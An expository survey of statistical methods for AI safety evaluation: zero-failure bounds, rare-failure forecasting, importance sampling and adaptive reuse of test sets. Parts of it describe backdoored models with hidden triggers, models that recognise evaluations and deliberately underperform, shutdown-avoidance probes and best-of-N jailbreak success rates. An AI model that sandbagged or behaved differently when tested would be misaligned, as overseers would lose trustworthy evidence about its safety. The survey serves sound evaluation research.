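With 100,000 trials, a halved rate and a twofold update (τ = 0.5), the boundary is 1.4 × 10^-5, or about one failure in 72,000 outputs. For rarer harms, even 100,000 clean trials would not halve the odds. The true rates are disputed and largely unmeasured, so Kaur does not claim that any category, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, lies below this boundary. For any category that does lie below it, Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging the benchmark and rely on other kinds of evidence.

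The choice of r has little effect on this conclusion. Comparing the elevated rate with zero instead of half that rate would lower the boundary to 0.7 × 10^-5. The limit of 100,000 trials matters more, since a laboratory that could run ten million would lower the boundary a hundredfold. But the trials have to be nearly independent, because correlation between prompts raises the boundary again, and a laboratory can produce ten million outputs much more easily than ten million unrelated prompts.

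### When a clean test is strong evidence

Kaur objects just as firmly to the view that safety benchmarks are worthless. If the elevated failure rate is 1%, 458 clean trials cut the odds that a model has that rate tenfold, and AdvBench has enough prompts for this. Keeping the chance of false certification below 5% at that rate takes 299 prompts, and seven of the eight test sets have at least that many.

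A clean test can even be stronger evidence than a test with one failure. The likelihood ratio for one failure in n trials is

Λ₁ = (1/r) × [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^(n − 1).

The factor 1/r appears because a failure is more likely under the elevated rate, twice as likely when r = 0.5. The other n − 1 trials had no failures, so they count as evidence of safety. With r = 0.5 and 520 prompts, a clean test and a test with one failure provide equally strong evidence in opposite directions when the elevated rate is 0.13%. At 0.2%, a clean test provides 0.75 bits in favour of safety, while a test with one failure provides 0.25 bits against it. At 0.01%, a test with one failure provides about 26 times as much evidence as a clean test.

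In Kaur's main example, which assumes an elevated failure rate of 1%, a clean test provides 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure. This is less striking than it sounds, because both results are evidence of safety. A model with a 1% failure rate would produce about five failures in 520 trials, so a single failure also suggests that the rate is lower. One failure counts against safety only if the elevated rate is below about 0.27%. It is then weaker evidence than a clean test only if that rate is also above 0.13%, which leaves a narrow range.

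The comparison also concerns only how often the model fails. A reproducible failure shows that the model can produce the harmful output, but a clean test is weak evidence that it cannot.

### Setting the threshold

The amount of evidence needed depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one. Release has the lower expected cost when the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1/L. Those odds equal the prior odds, O, multiplied by Λ, so the test has to reach

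Λ ≤ τ = 1/(L × O).

If a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay and starts from even odds, τ is 0.01. A clean test then needs 915 prompts if the elevated rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. Starting odds of ten to one in favour of safety would halve both numbers.

Because the required sample size depends on the logarithm of τ, raising L from 100 to a million only triples it. Making the elevated rate a hundred times lower multiplies the sample size by a hundred. In practice, these changes go together, since people usually tolerate only a lower failure rate for a more severe harm. The rule also simplifies the problem by allowing the failure rate only two possible values.

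### Testing whether a capability is absent

Developers often want to report that a model lacks a dangerous capability. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, treats this claim as a one-sided hypothesis test. A trial counts as a success if the model shows the capability. The test starts by assuming that the success rate is at least p₀, a threshold set by policy. Testers may conclude that the rate is below p₀ only if a model with a success rate of exactly p₀ would have at most a 5% chance of producing as few successes as they saw.

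When there are no successes, the condition is (1 − p₀)^n ≤ 0.05, the same equation as for the zero-failure bound. A 1% threshold therefore requires 299 trials, or 473 if the testers decide beforehand to allow one success. Such a test can easily fail a model whose true rate is below the threshold. With 299 trials and no successes allowed, a model with a true rate of 0.1% passes 74% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.5% passes 22% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that several widely cited published evaluations had too little statistical power for the thresholds implied by their own policy claims.

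They also offer a sequential version, which recalculates a likelihood ratio as results arrive and stops testing once the ratio is high or low enough. When the capability is absent, the sequential version needs up to 40% fewer trials on average. For reports that cover many capabilities, they provide the Bonferroni correction and the related Simes correction.

A developer who claims only that every capability on a list is below the threshold does not need to correct for multiple tests. If one capability is actually above the threshold, the developer will make that claim only when the test for that capability wrongly clears it, which happens at most 5% of the time. The correction is necessary when a developer reports each capability separately and may clear some but not others.

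Calling a capability "absent" when its success rate is below 1% overstates the result, and the rate depends on how hard the testers tried to elicit the capability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that failing to elicit a capability is not strong evidence that a model lacks it. Further training, better tools or new ways of prompting can make a model succeed at a task it previously failed, and testers have no principled way to tell whether they have found the best method. The paper argues that this problem is more serious for autonomous systems, whose full potential matters, than for misuse, where testers need to consider only what human users could elicit.

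### Inputs that the test leaves out

Every bound so far holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the test prompts. Kaur argues that a clean test places no limit on failures when inputs are drawn differently. Suppose a model fails only on one kind of input, which is extremely rare in the test but makes up almost all of what users type. The model will probably pass the test and then fail almost every time in deployment. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about ordinary software, whose reliability can differ greatly between sites that use it differently.

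To draw conclusions about deployment, testers need an assumption that links it to the test. They could assume, for example, that no kind of input is more than w times as common in deployment as in the test. The failure rate in deployment is then at most w times the rate in the test. A clean run on AdvBench gives an upper bound of 0.57%, so if w is 10, the bound for deployment is 5.7%. If the test omits a kind of input that occurs in deployment, no finite w satisfies the assumption.

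Kaur found a gap in wording between benchmark prompts and ordinary user queries, which suggests that this assumption needs checking. The gap was almost the same on a neural measure of meaning. On another measure, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the user queries, so agreement between the two benchmarks would not show that either represents real use. However, the comparison leaves out real attacks. It also measures differences in text rather than failure rates, which could be similar for quite different prompts.

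Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves theorems about the mismatch between testing and deployment when testers see only a model's inputs and outputs. In one motivating example, developers rarely test a self-driving car in snow, and someone in a snowy region then buys it. In the formal version, an unsafe model behaves exactly like a safe one except when the input contains a trigger, which appears with probability ε in the test and a higher probability δ in deployment.

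With probability (1 − ε)^m, a random test of m inputs contains no trigger, and its results are then the same for both models. The true risks differ by at least δ × L, where L now stands for the difference in average loss between inputs with and without the trigger. Srivastava proves that for at least one of the two models, any method of estimating the risk has an average error of at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

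For example, suppose the trigger appears in one test input in 10,000 but in 10% of real inputs. The unsafe model always fails on it, and the safe model never fails. After 1,000 test inputs, the average error is at least 2.3 percentage points for one of the models.

The abstract extends this to adaptive testers, who choose each input after seeing earlier outputs, but the theorem for them is much weaker. It places the trigger at random among all possible inputs, so each new input hits it with probability ε however the tester chooses. The trigger is then equally rare in deployment, on average. The guaranteed error is (εL/4)(1 − mε), or about 0.002 percentage points in the same example, so the theorem does not show that an adaptive tester would miss a large risk.

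Srivastava uses cryptography to construct a large risk that no practical tester can find. The trigger is a pair of codes that match under a secret function, and only someone with the key can produce a match for a given code. Every input in deployment contains such a match, but a tester without the key has almost no chance of finding one. The result assumes that the cryptography is secure and that the tester cannot compute the function. The model has a deliberately planted backdoor, and someone has to supply the trigger.

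Srivastava also proposes that testers get around these limits by using samples from real use and a probe that detects the trigger from the model's internal state. The proof for this part is wrong because the formula meant to correct for the probe's mistakes works only in special cases. If 10% of inputs contain the trigger and the probe is right 90% of the time, the formula meant to give the loss on triggered inputs instead gives about 56% of that loss plus 44% of the loss on ordinary inputs.

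All these theorems concern worst cases, and Srivastava states that they do not imply that typical trained models contain hidden triggers. But a model can have a trigger that nobody planted. If it can tell tests from real use, any sign of real use can act as a trigger, and the probability of that sign appearing in a test may be close to zero. Srivastava and Kaur both cite evidence that language models can recognise evaluations, and Kaur also cites research in which models deliberately underperformed on evaluations.

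More prompts may not help in that case. Kaur points out that if a model detects the test and uses a single strategy throughout, its answers can reveal only that strategy. A model that would behave well in any test it recognised would pass 100,000 trials as easily as 100, whatever its failure rate in real use.

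## The case for forecasting rare failures from small samples

A test with no failures is weak evidence about rare harms, partly because each trial yields only a pass or a fail. Suppose two models each answer the same 1,000 prompts once. For one model, no prompt has more than a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a harmful answer, while for the other, ten prompts have a 1% chance each. The riskier model still has a 90% chance of passing every trial, which would make its record identical to the safer model's. Measuring the chance of failure on each prompt would reveal the difference. Testers could also track how the highest chance rises as they add prompts, and extrapolate to more prompts than they can test.

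Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, turned this idea into a forecasting method. They start from each prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that an output sampled from that prompt shows the behaviour. If a model refuses a prompt 9,999 times in 10,000, the elicitation probability is one in 10,000, and a tester who samples the prompt once will almost certainly record a pass.

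### Scoring each prompt

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the probability of a whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Testers who can see these probabilities can therefore calculate the chance of one specific harmful sentence in a single pass, even if it is one in a trillion. Jones and colleagues used this method for most of their experiments, but it covers only one of the many forms a harmful answer can take. They also measured the probability of a single revealing keyword given the words before it. This is usually higher, but an attacker could exploit it only by writing the start of the model's answer. The most realistic measure is the share of sampled outputs that contain the keyword. It takes a lot of compute, and with 100 outputs per prompt the smallest non-zero value is 1%.

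Because elicitation probabilities span many orders of magnitude, the method converts each probability p to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. The score is −2.6 for a probability of one in a million, −1.5 for 1% and 0.4 for 50%.

The forecast comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the worst flood in a century. Its central theorem concerns the maximum of many independent draws. If the distribution of that maximum settles into a stable shape after rescaling, the shape must belong to one of three families. Jones and colleagues assume that the highest scores follow the Gumbel family. For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, the probability that a score exceeds x is

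S(x) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)).

When x is large, the inner term e^(−(x − μ)/β) is tiny, and 1 − exp(−ε) is close to ε for any tiny ε. Taking logarithms then gives

log S(x) ≈ −(x − μ)/β,

which is a straight line in x. One prompt in n exceeds the score at which S(x) = 1/n, so that score should rise in a straight line with log n.

The reason for choosing the Gumbel family is an analogy with training, where the negative log-probability of the correct text falls as a power of the amount of computation. Trying more prompts and keeping the best one is also a kind of optimisation, so the negative log-probability of the harmful text might fall in the same way. The analogy doesn't prove that the choice is right, and the case for the method depends mainly on how accurate its forecasts are.

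To make a forecast, testers fit a straight line by least squares to the ten highest scores in the evaluation, then extend it. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. Between these two points, −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Extending the straight line means that −log p falls by a third of its current value with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The highest elicitation probability would then be about 0.2% among 10,000 prompts and about 1.7% among 100,000.

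### What the forecasts got right

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts. The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%, and testers find it by reading off where the line crosses that threshold. The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one harmful output when each of n prompts gets a single response:

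1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

This is the product formula with a separate elicitation probability for each prompt, so the aggregate risk can be high even if no single prompt is dangerous.

For the main experiments, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that would help with any request wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, all from 2024. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 prompts and forecast the worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000 others. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores, which assumes that −log p is log-normal. They report average errors in powers of ten, which the table converts into factors.

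| Forecast | Typical error, straight-line tail | Typical error, log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Behaviour frequency | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 prompts | 19-fold | 330-fold |

The straight-line forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was much larger than tenfold, so some of the other 28% must have missed by far more. If both figures cover the same forecasts, that 28% missed by an average factor of at least 2,000. The straight line underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline, so it more often overestimated the risk.

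Larger evaluations reduced the typical error for worst-query risk from about 105-fold with 100 prompts to 22-fold with 1,000. This makes sense because the theory describes only the extreme tail, and the ten highest scores are the top 10% of a sample of 100 but the top 1% of a sample of 1,000. Even if the tail is perfectly straight, though, the best possible estimate of its slope from only ten values has a standard error of roughly 30%. In the example above, that error alone would spread the forecast for 100,000 prompts from about 0.5% to 4%. Jones and colleagues do not give intervals for their forecasts and list this as future work.

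In a smaller test with repeated sampling, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered each of 10,000 prompts at least 100 times. The forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would have an elicitation probability above 50%. In another experiment, which involved no attacker, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown under 100,000 different system prompts, the instructions a developer uses to set up a model. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, against 12 for the baseline. A developer would most need a forecast when no system prompt in the evaluation had pushed that probability above 50%, and in those cases the average error rose to 14 points and the baseline's to 18. Choosing between two options is also far simpler than acting in an open-ended task.

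### Forecasting repeated attempts

An attacker can also make the same request many times. The best-of-k rate is the share of prompts for which at least one of k sampled attempts counts as a failure, and its growth depends on how much the prompts differ. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict the rate at 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts per prompt. They assume that the prompts' success probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and they choose the values that make the observed counts most likely. For large k, the share of prompts that have still not failed is then proportional to k^(−α). If R(n) is the measured rate after n attempts, the forecast for a larger number N is

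R(N) = 1 − (1 − R(n)) × (n/N)^α.

If 20% of prompts have survived 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 8% should survive 1,000. When many prompts have success probabilities close to zero, α is small and the rate climbs slowly.

Feng and colleagues tested the formula on 159 harmful requests with three attack methods, two models and two graders. Its average error was 1.66 percentage points, and its largest was 6 points, when it forecast 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%. A simpler method, which treats each prompt's observed success rate as its true one, had an average error of 12.04 points because it assumes that a prompt with no successes in 100 attempts will never produce one. The growth rate also matters for comparing attacks. On GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to letters and capitals worked less often than a trained attack at the first attempt, but overtook it by the fifteenth.

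In these tests, however, at least 72% of requests had succeeded by the thousandth attempt. The tests show that testers can extend a curve already well above zero, which is easier than forecasting a harm nobody has yet seen. The beta distribution can also fit badly. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied it to another attack on three models, after adding a group of prompts that never fail. For 1,000 attempts, the fit predicted success rates of 64.5%, 21.5% and 14.4%, but the measured rates were already 67%, 22% and 15% after 100 attempts. A best-of-k rate cannot fall as k grows, so the forecasts were impossible. Some requests had succeeded on nearly every attempt and others only rarely, and a single beta curve could not describe both groups. The paper therefore drew no conclusion beyond 100 attempts. Feng and colleagues' formula would have matched the data at 100 attempts, because it starts from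 the measured rate, but its forecast would still depend on an α from the same kind of curve.

### Sampling where failures are common

Testers can also use importance sampling, which avoids extending a curve. They sample from a distribution in which failures are common and then correct for the change. If a prompt is 100 times as common in the altered distribution as in the original, each failure on it counts as a hundredth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as the altered distribution can produce every failure that the original can.

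In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this problem in small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. They estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the model's most likely output. They compared importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token, with a method that fits a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolates. Importance sampling did better, and both beat ordinary sampling.

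For the rarest tokens, though, the search often finds no suitable input and returns an estimate of zero, as Parulekar and Liu (2026) explain in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Wu and Hilton corrected for this when they scored the methods, but the correction used the true probabilities, which a tester would not have. Parulekar and Liu instead split one rare event into a chain of more common ones. For instance, a one-in-a-million event can be split into six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance given the step before. They sample the model's internal values rather than text, so the accuracy of their estimate depends on how well the distribution they fit matches those values. Their method was usually more accurate than its strongest rival when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, the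 rival could score better because it tended to overestimate.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applied importance sampling to larger models. Five nines means 99.999% reliability, or at most one failure in 100,000. The tests used school mathematics problems built from templates, each with about 100,000 combinations of names and numbers. A problem counted as a failure if the majority of several sampled answers was wrong. The failures clustered strongly. On one template, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, involved the fraction 2/7.

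Their method learns where the failures are by sampling all values equally at first, then shifting over ten rounds towards values that appear in failures. The final estimate weights each failure by its original probability. Between 10% and 50% of the final samples still come from the original distribution, in case the search has missed some failures.

The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template. It fell to under threefold when the majority vote used 8 answers instead of 16, because smaller votes let through more random errors. Across 17 pairs of model and template, with the largest majority votes and 10% of samples from the original distribution, the median saving was 4.6-fold, and one pair showed no saving.

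Kim and colleagues repeated each estimate 100 times and reported only the settings where their 99% intervals contained the true rate about 99% of the time. They calculated the true rate from a billion draws of stored outputs. Testers of a new model would have no such reference, so they could not tell in advance which settings to trust. Most of the measured failure rates were also well above the 0.001% allowed by the five-nines target. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time, about 25 times that limit. Where no failures appeared, they used the ordinary exact bound, which gives an upper limit of 0.00053%.

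Importance sampling can also change the model instead of the prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes steering a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sampling answers from that version, and reweighting them to match the original model's probabilities.

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, use an unsafe version differently, by blending it with the original. They took Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and a copy whose ability to refuse had been largely disabled, and combined the two models' scores for each next token. Once the rate of harmful answers was below 50%, its logarithm fell in roughly a straight line as the blend moved towards the original. They measured the rate at blends where harmful answers were common enough to count, then extended the line to estimate the original model's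 rate.

They tested this on requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100, trying to separate those it would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it would not. Their method matched ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer outputs, and it did better than importance sampling. But the test only measures whether the method ranks the requests correctly, and a method can do that while getting every rate wrong by a factor of ten. The straight line was observed in one small model, and there is no theory to explain it. Developers usually have less safe versions of their own models, which outside testers often lack.

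### Bounds that do not depend on a curve

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, by Nazeri, Abate and colleagues, offers a stronger guarantee for a single prompt. All possible answers to a prompt form a tree that branches at each token, and the model gives every branch a probability. If a partial answer is already harmful, the method counts all its continuations as harmful too. Adding up the probabilities of the separate harmful branches found so far gives a lower bound on the true elicitation probability. The full tree is too large to search, so the method compares the model's internal state with its state during known harmful answers and explores the most similar branches first. If this similarity is a poor guide to harm, the bound is less useful but still correct.

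In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, was asked for the ingredients of an explosive. Ordinary sampling, limited to 1,000 tokens, found no harmful answers and gave a 95% interval from zero to about 5%. The tree search proved that the probability was at least 6 × 10^-7 at one temperature setting. The upper bound from sampling is about 80,000 times this lower bound. For a similar request to Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the best lower bound was only 3 × 10^-14.

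Testers need an upper bound on the failure rate to show that a model is safe, since a lower bound can only show that it sometimes fails. They can get an upper bound by adding the probability of all unexplored branches to the lower bound. If the explored branches cover 95% of the probability, and the harmful ones among them account for 0.1% of the total, the true rate lies between 0.1% and 5.1%. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) uses a similar approach to report certified upper and lower bounds. To show that a failure rate is below one in a million, testers would have to leave less than a millionth of the probability unexplored, which is infeasible for long answers.

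The bound also depends on the grader. In the explosives tests, the grader was a short list of chemical names, so the bound applies to the appearance of those words, whether or not the answer would help anyone. A grader that evaluates the whole answer might pass one with a harmful opening that the model later retracts, and the bound would then fail.

### When the tail changes shape

Only the tree search gives a bound that is certain, given the grader. The other methods give estimates, each with its own condition.

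| Method | Result | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Forecast without an interval | The highest scores stay on a straight line |
| Feng and colleagues | Forecast with an approximate interval | Success probabilities follow a beta distribution |
| Kim and colleagues | Estimate with an approximate interval | The search finds the important failures |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Forecast without an interval | The straight line continues to the original model |
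| *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* | Certain lower bound | Harmful partial answers stay harmful |

Extreme-value theory does not guarantee the straight line that Jones and colleagues need. The maximum of many draws from a bell curve also tends towards a Gumbel distribution, but the tail of a bell curve keeps bending downwards. A line through its one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 points predicts a score for the best prompt in 100,000 that only about one prompt in 500,000 would reach. The line therefore exaggerates the risk, and the error grows the further the forecast extends. Jones and colleagues noticed the same pattern when they used their forecasts to decide which of two models should write attack prompts.

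The more dangerous error is a forecast that is too low. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that works half the time. A sample of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no such prompt. In that case, the ten highest scores would not reflect the trick, and, as with Srivastava's hidden triggers, no other calculation on the sample could reveal it. Among 90,000 prompts in deployment, about nine would use the trick.

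How far a forecast extrapolates matters for the same reason. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, since checking longer ones would take millions or billions of prompts. They expect the method to extend to real deployments with only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. But going from 1,000 prompts to a billion covers six orders of magnitude, twice the longest range they tested, so the tail is more likely to change somewhere within that range.

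Jones and colleagues also restrict their misuse forecasts to non-adaptive adversaries, who do not adjust their prompts in response to the model's answers. The method requires the prompts in the test and in deployment to be independent draws from the same distribution, so it does not cover the mismatches between testing and real use that limit what a clean test record can show. Under that condition, the highest score depends only on how many prompts people try. An attacker who reads a partial answer and rewrites the request is drawing from a different distribution at every step. The highest score then depends on how well the attacker searches, and a hundred skilled attempts could produce a higher score than 90,000 random ones. They suggest updating the forecasts from live traffic, which would help developers notice such a shift, but only after it had begun.

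## The case for budgeting the reuse of a test set

A test set loses its validity when developers adapt to its scores, much as forecasts fail when attackers adapt to a model's answers. The usual confidence intervals assume that the system does not depend on which prompts are in the test. This is true the first time a developer runs the test on an independent sample. If the developer then changes the system in response to the score and runs the same test again, the new system depends partly on those prompts, even if nobody has read them or trained on them.

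The study of this problem is called adaptive data analysis, and *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) was its founding paper. Researchers in the field argue that developers can safely reuse a test set many times if they limit how much information each use reveals and keep a running total of what has been revealed.

### Overfitting through scores alone

Blum and Hardt (2015) show in *The Ladder* how scores alone can mislead. Suppose a test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers, and a participant who knows nothing about the subject can submit answers and see the overall score. The participant submits 400 sets of random guesses. Each set is right about half the time, but luck moves the scores by about 0.8 percentage points, so roughly half of the sets score above 50%. The participant keeps those sets and, in one last submission, answers each question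 the way most of them did.

The sets that scored above 50% agree with the hidden answers about 0.6 points more often than chance, on average. A majority vote adds up these small advantages. The last submission is right on about 57% of the test questions but only 50% of new ones, so its failure rate appears to be 43% when it is 50%. The error grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of questions.

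The Bonferroni correction does not prevent this. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n independent results between 0 and 1 lies within

√(ln(2/α)/(2n))

of its true value with probability at least 1 − α. Dividing a 5% risk of error among all 401 submissions gives a margin of ±3.5 points. That margin is valid for the 400 random submissions, but the last one is off by 7 points because it depends on the earlier scores. Bonferroni counts only the submissions that the participant made. Different scores would have led to a different last submission, and the correction would have to cover all of those possibilities too.

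### Privacy as protection against overfitting

One way to limit what a look reveals comes from research on protecting personal records. Differential privacy requires that changing one item in a dataset barely changes the probability of any result. A randomised analysis A is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one item and any set of results O,

P[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × P[A(S′) ∈ O].

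If ε is 0.1, changing one item can raise the probability of a result by at most 10.5%. A weaker version of the definition adds a small number δ to the right-hand side.

A developer can use a private analysis of the test prompts to choose between versions of a system. Replacing one test prompt with a fresh prompt from the same population then changes the probability of choosing each version by at most a factor of e^ε. The new choice doesn't depend on the old prompt, so on average the chosen version fails on it as often as on any new prompt. The average failure rate on test prompts is therefore within a factor of e^ε of the average on new prompts. If ε is 0.1 and the average test rate is 5%, the average true rate is at most about 5.5%.

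This argument applies to averages over many repetitions of the whole process. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) prove in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that a large error is also unlikely in any single repetition.

A simple way to make a failure rate private is to add random noise before anyone sees it. Changing one of n test items moves the measured rate by at most 1/n, so Laplace noise with an average size of 1/(nε) is enough. With 1,000 prompts and an ε of 0.1, the noise has an average size of one percentage point.

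### Adding up many looks

A composition bound limits the total loss from many steps, given a limit on each step. If a developer runs k analyses that are each ε-private, basic composition gives a total of

kε.

This holds even if the developer chooses each analysis after seeing the earlier results. Advanced composition gives a total of

ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1),

where δ′ is the small number added in the weaker definition. The saving arises because the privacy losses of separate analyses vary and partly cancel, so their total is very unlikely to reach the maximum.

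For k = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 10^-6, basic composition gives a total of 10, and the advanced formula gives about 6.3 (5.26 from the first term and 1.05 from the second). With the same ε and δ′ but fewer than about 35 analyses, basic composition gives the lower total. Neither formula is exact. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (Cadir, Najib and Shkel, 2026) reviews later work that calculates the worst case exactly, and extends that work to analyses that satisfy several privacy limits at once.

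A total of 6.3 is still far too high to protect a test set, since e^6.3 is more than 500. To keep the total at 0.1 over 100 analyses, each analysis can have an ε of at most 0.001 under basic composition or about 0.0019 under advanced composition. With 10,000 analyses, the limits are 0.00001 and about 0.00019, so the advantage of advanced composition grows with the number of analyses.

### How many test items reuse requires

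Suppose a developer asks k questions of an n-item test set and wants every answer accurate to within τ. The noise must be no larger than about τ, which requires an ε of about 1/(nτ) for each answer. The total privacy loss must also stay below about τ so that the results hold for new items. Under advanced composition the total is roughly √k/(nτ), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the test needs about √k/τ² items. Under basic composition it would need about k/τ², which is no better than collecting a new test set for every question.

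| Method | Growth in test items with k analyses | Increase from 100 to 10,000 analyses |
|---|---|---|
| One test set, all analyses fixed in advance | log k | 1.6-fold |
| One test set, private answers | about √k | 10-fold |
| New test set for each analysis | about k | 100-fold |

The square root is close to the best possible result. Dwork and colleagues cite proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer more than about n² adaptive questions from n items.

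But these growth rates leave out large constants. One theorem that Dwork and colleagues use would require about 1.8 million test items to guarantee a margin of ±5 points with 95% confidence, even for a single analysis. Hoeffding's inequality requires 738 if that analysis is fixed in advance. Later proofs have improved the constants, but private answers are still most useful for very large test sets that are analyzed many times.

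### Thresholdout and the Ladder

Thresholdout, an algorithm by Dwork and colleagues, limits privacy loss by giving detailed answers only when necessary. The developer can use one set of items freely, but a second set, the holdout, stays hidden. For each version of the system, Thresholdout does the following:

1. It calculates the failure rate on the open set and on the holdout.
2. It compares the two rates, adding noise to the comparison.
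3. If they are close, it returns the rate on the open set.
4. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout rate with added noise and deducts one from a budget of such answers.

The developer already knows the rate on the open set, so when Thresholdout repeats it, the developer learns only that the holdout rate is close to it. Most of the privacy loss comes from versions that have overfitted to the open set. The number of versions a developer can check grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number that overfit grows no faster than the square of that size. With a threshold of four points, Thresholdout would defeat the guessing attack, because nearly every random set of answers would score about 50% on both the open and holdout questions, and the participant would not learn which answers to keep.

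The Ladder, by Blum and Hardt, is for competitions in which only the best score so far matters. It compares each submission's error rate with the lowest published one. If the new rate is lower by more than a fixed step η, the Ladder rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and publishes it. Otherwise it repeats the old rate, so a participant cannot learn from small fluctuations. With n test examples and k submissions, the worst-case error is on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which grows very slowly with k.

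In a simulated guessing attack, an ordinary leaderboard's score became strongly biased, while the Ladder's stayed within the range that luck alone would produce. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions from a real competition. The Ladder changed only a few places among the top ten, and the differences were not statistically significant. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the replay shows mainly that the Ladder does no harm when participants are honest.

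The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. With 10,000 test items, 1,000 submissions and a step of five points, the proof limits the error only to about 16 points. A five-point step would also be useless for a system that already fails less than 5% of the time, because no later version could improve by that much. Participants can weaken the guarantee further by opening extra accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

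### Counting the possible histories

A simpler approach needs no noise and works with small test sets. Suppose a developer receives ten yes-or-no answers from a test, such as whether each new version is better than the last. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible sequences of answers. If the developer learns nothing else about the test, each sequence leads to one final system that does not otherwise depend on the test items. An ordinary confidence interval is therefore valid for each system, and the union bound covers all of them if each interval gets 1/1,024 of the permitted error probability.

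With 1,000 items, the 95% Hoeffding margin for a system fixed in advance is ±4.3 points. After ten yes-or-no answers, the formula becomes

√((ln(2/0.05) + 10 ln 2)/2000) = 0.073,

or ±7.3 points. This is a much smaller loss than ten looks might suggest, because the number of histories affects the margin only through its logarithm.

The same correction works for the zero-failure bound, which is more useful when failures are rare. If the final system passes all 1,000 trials, the upper bound is the solution of

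(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05/1024, which gives p = 0.99%.

Without the ten answers, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.30%. Restoring that bound would take about 3,300 clean trials, while using a new set of 1,000 for each of the ten checks and the final test would take 11,000.

More detailed feedback raises the upper bound much more. If the developer saw the exact number of failures each time, there would be 1,001 possible answers instead of two, and the bound after ten looks would be 7.0%. Answers raise the bound only a little when most of them are predictable. Suppose the developer asks 100 yes-or-no questions but agrees to stop after three surprising answers. There are then only about 167,000 possible histories instead of 2^100, and the bound is 1.5%. Dwork and colleagues use this idea in a second algorithm, SparseValidate. The proof for the Ladder is similar because a score can improve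 by a full step only a limited number of times, so a short list of those improvements describes the whole history.

### Feedback on several criteria

Readers of a system card may give different weights to its categories of harm. Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that these differences weaken the Ladder's protection. Suppose three successive versions have error rates on two criteria of 10% and 90%, 40% and 40%, and 90% and 10%. The second version sets a record if both criteria count equally, and the third does if only the second criterion counts. A single overall score limits the number of large improvements, but with many criteria almost every version can be the best under some weighting.

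For a fixed number of criteria, the number of test items needed to track the best score under every weighting provably grows with log k. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant times log k, the requirement grows with √k, as it does for fully adaptive questions. This is true even if the leaderboard reveals only which model is approximately the best.

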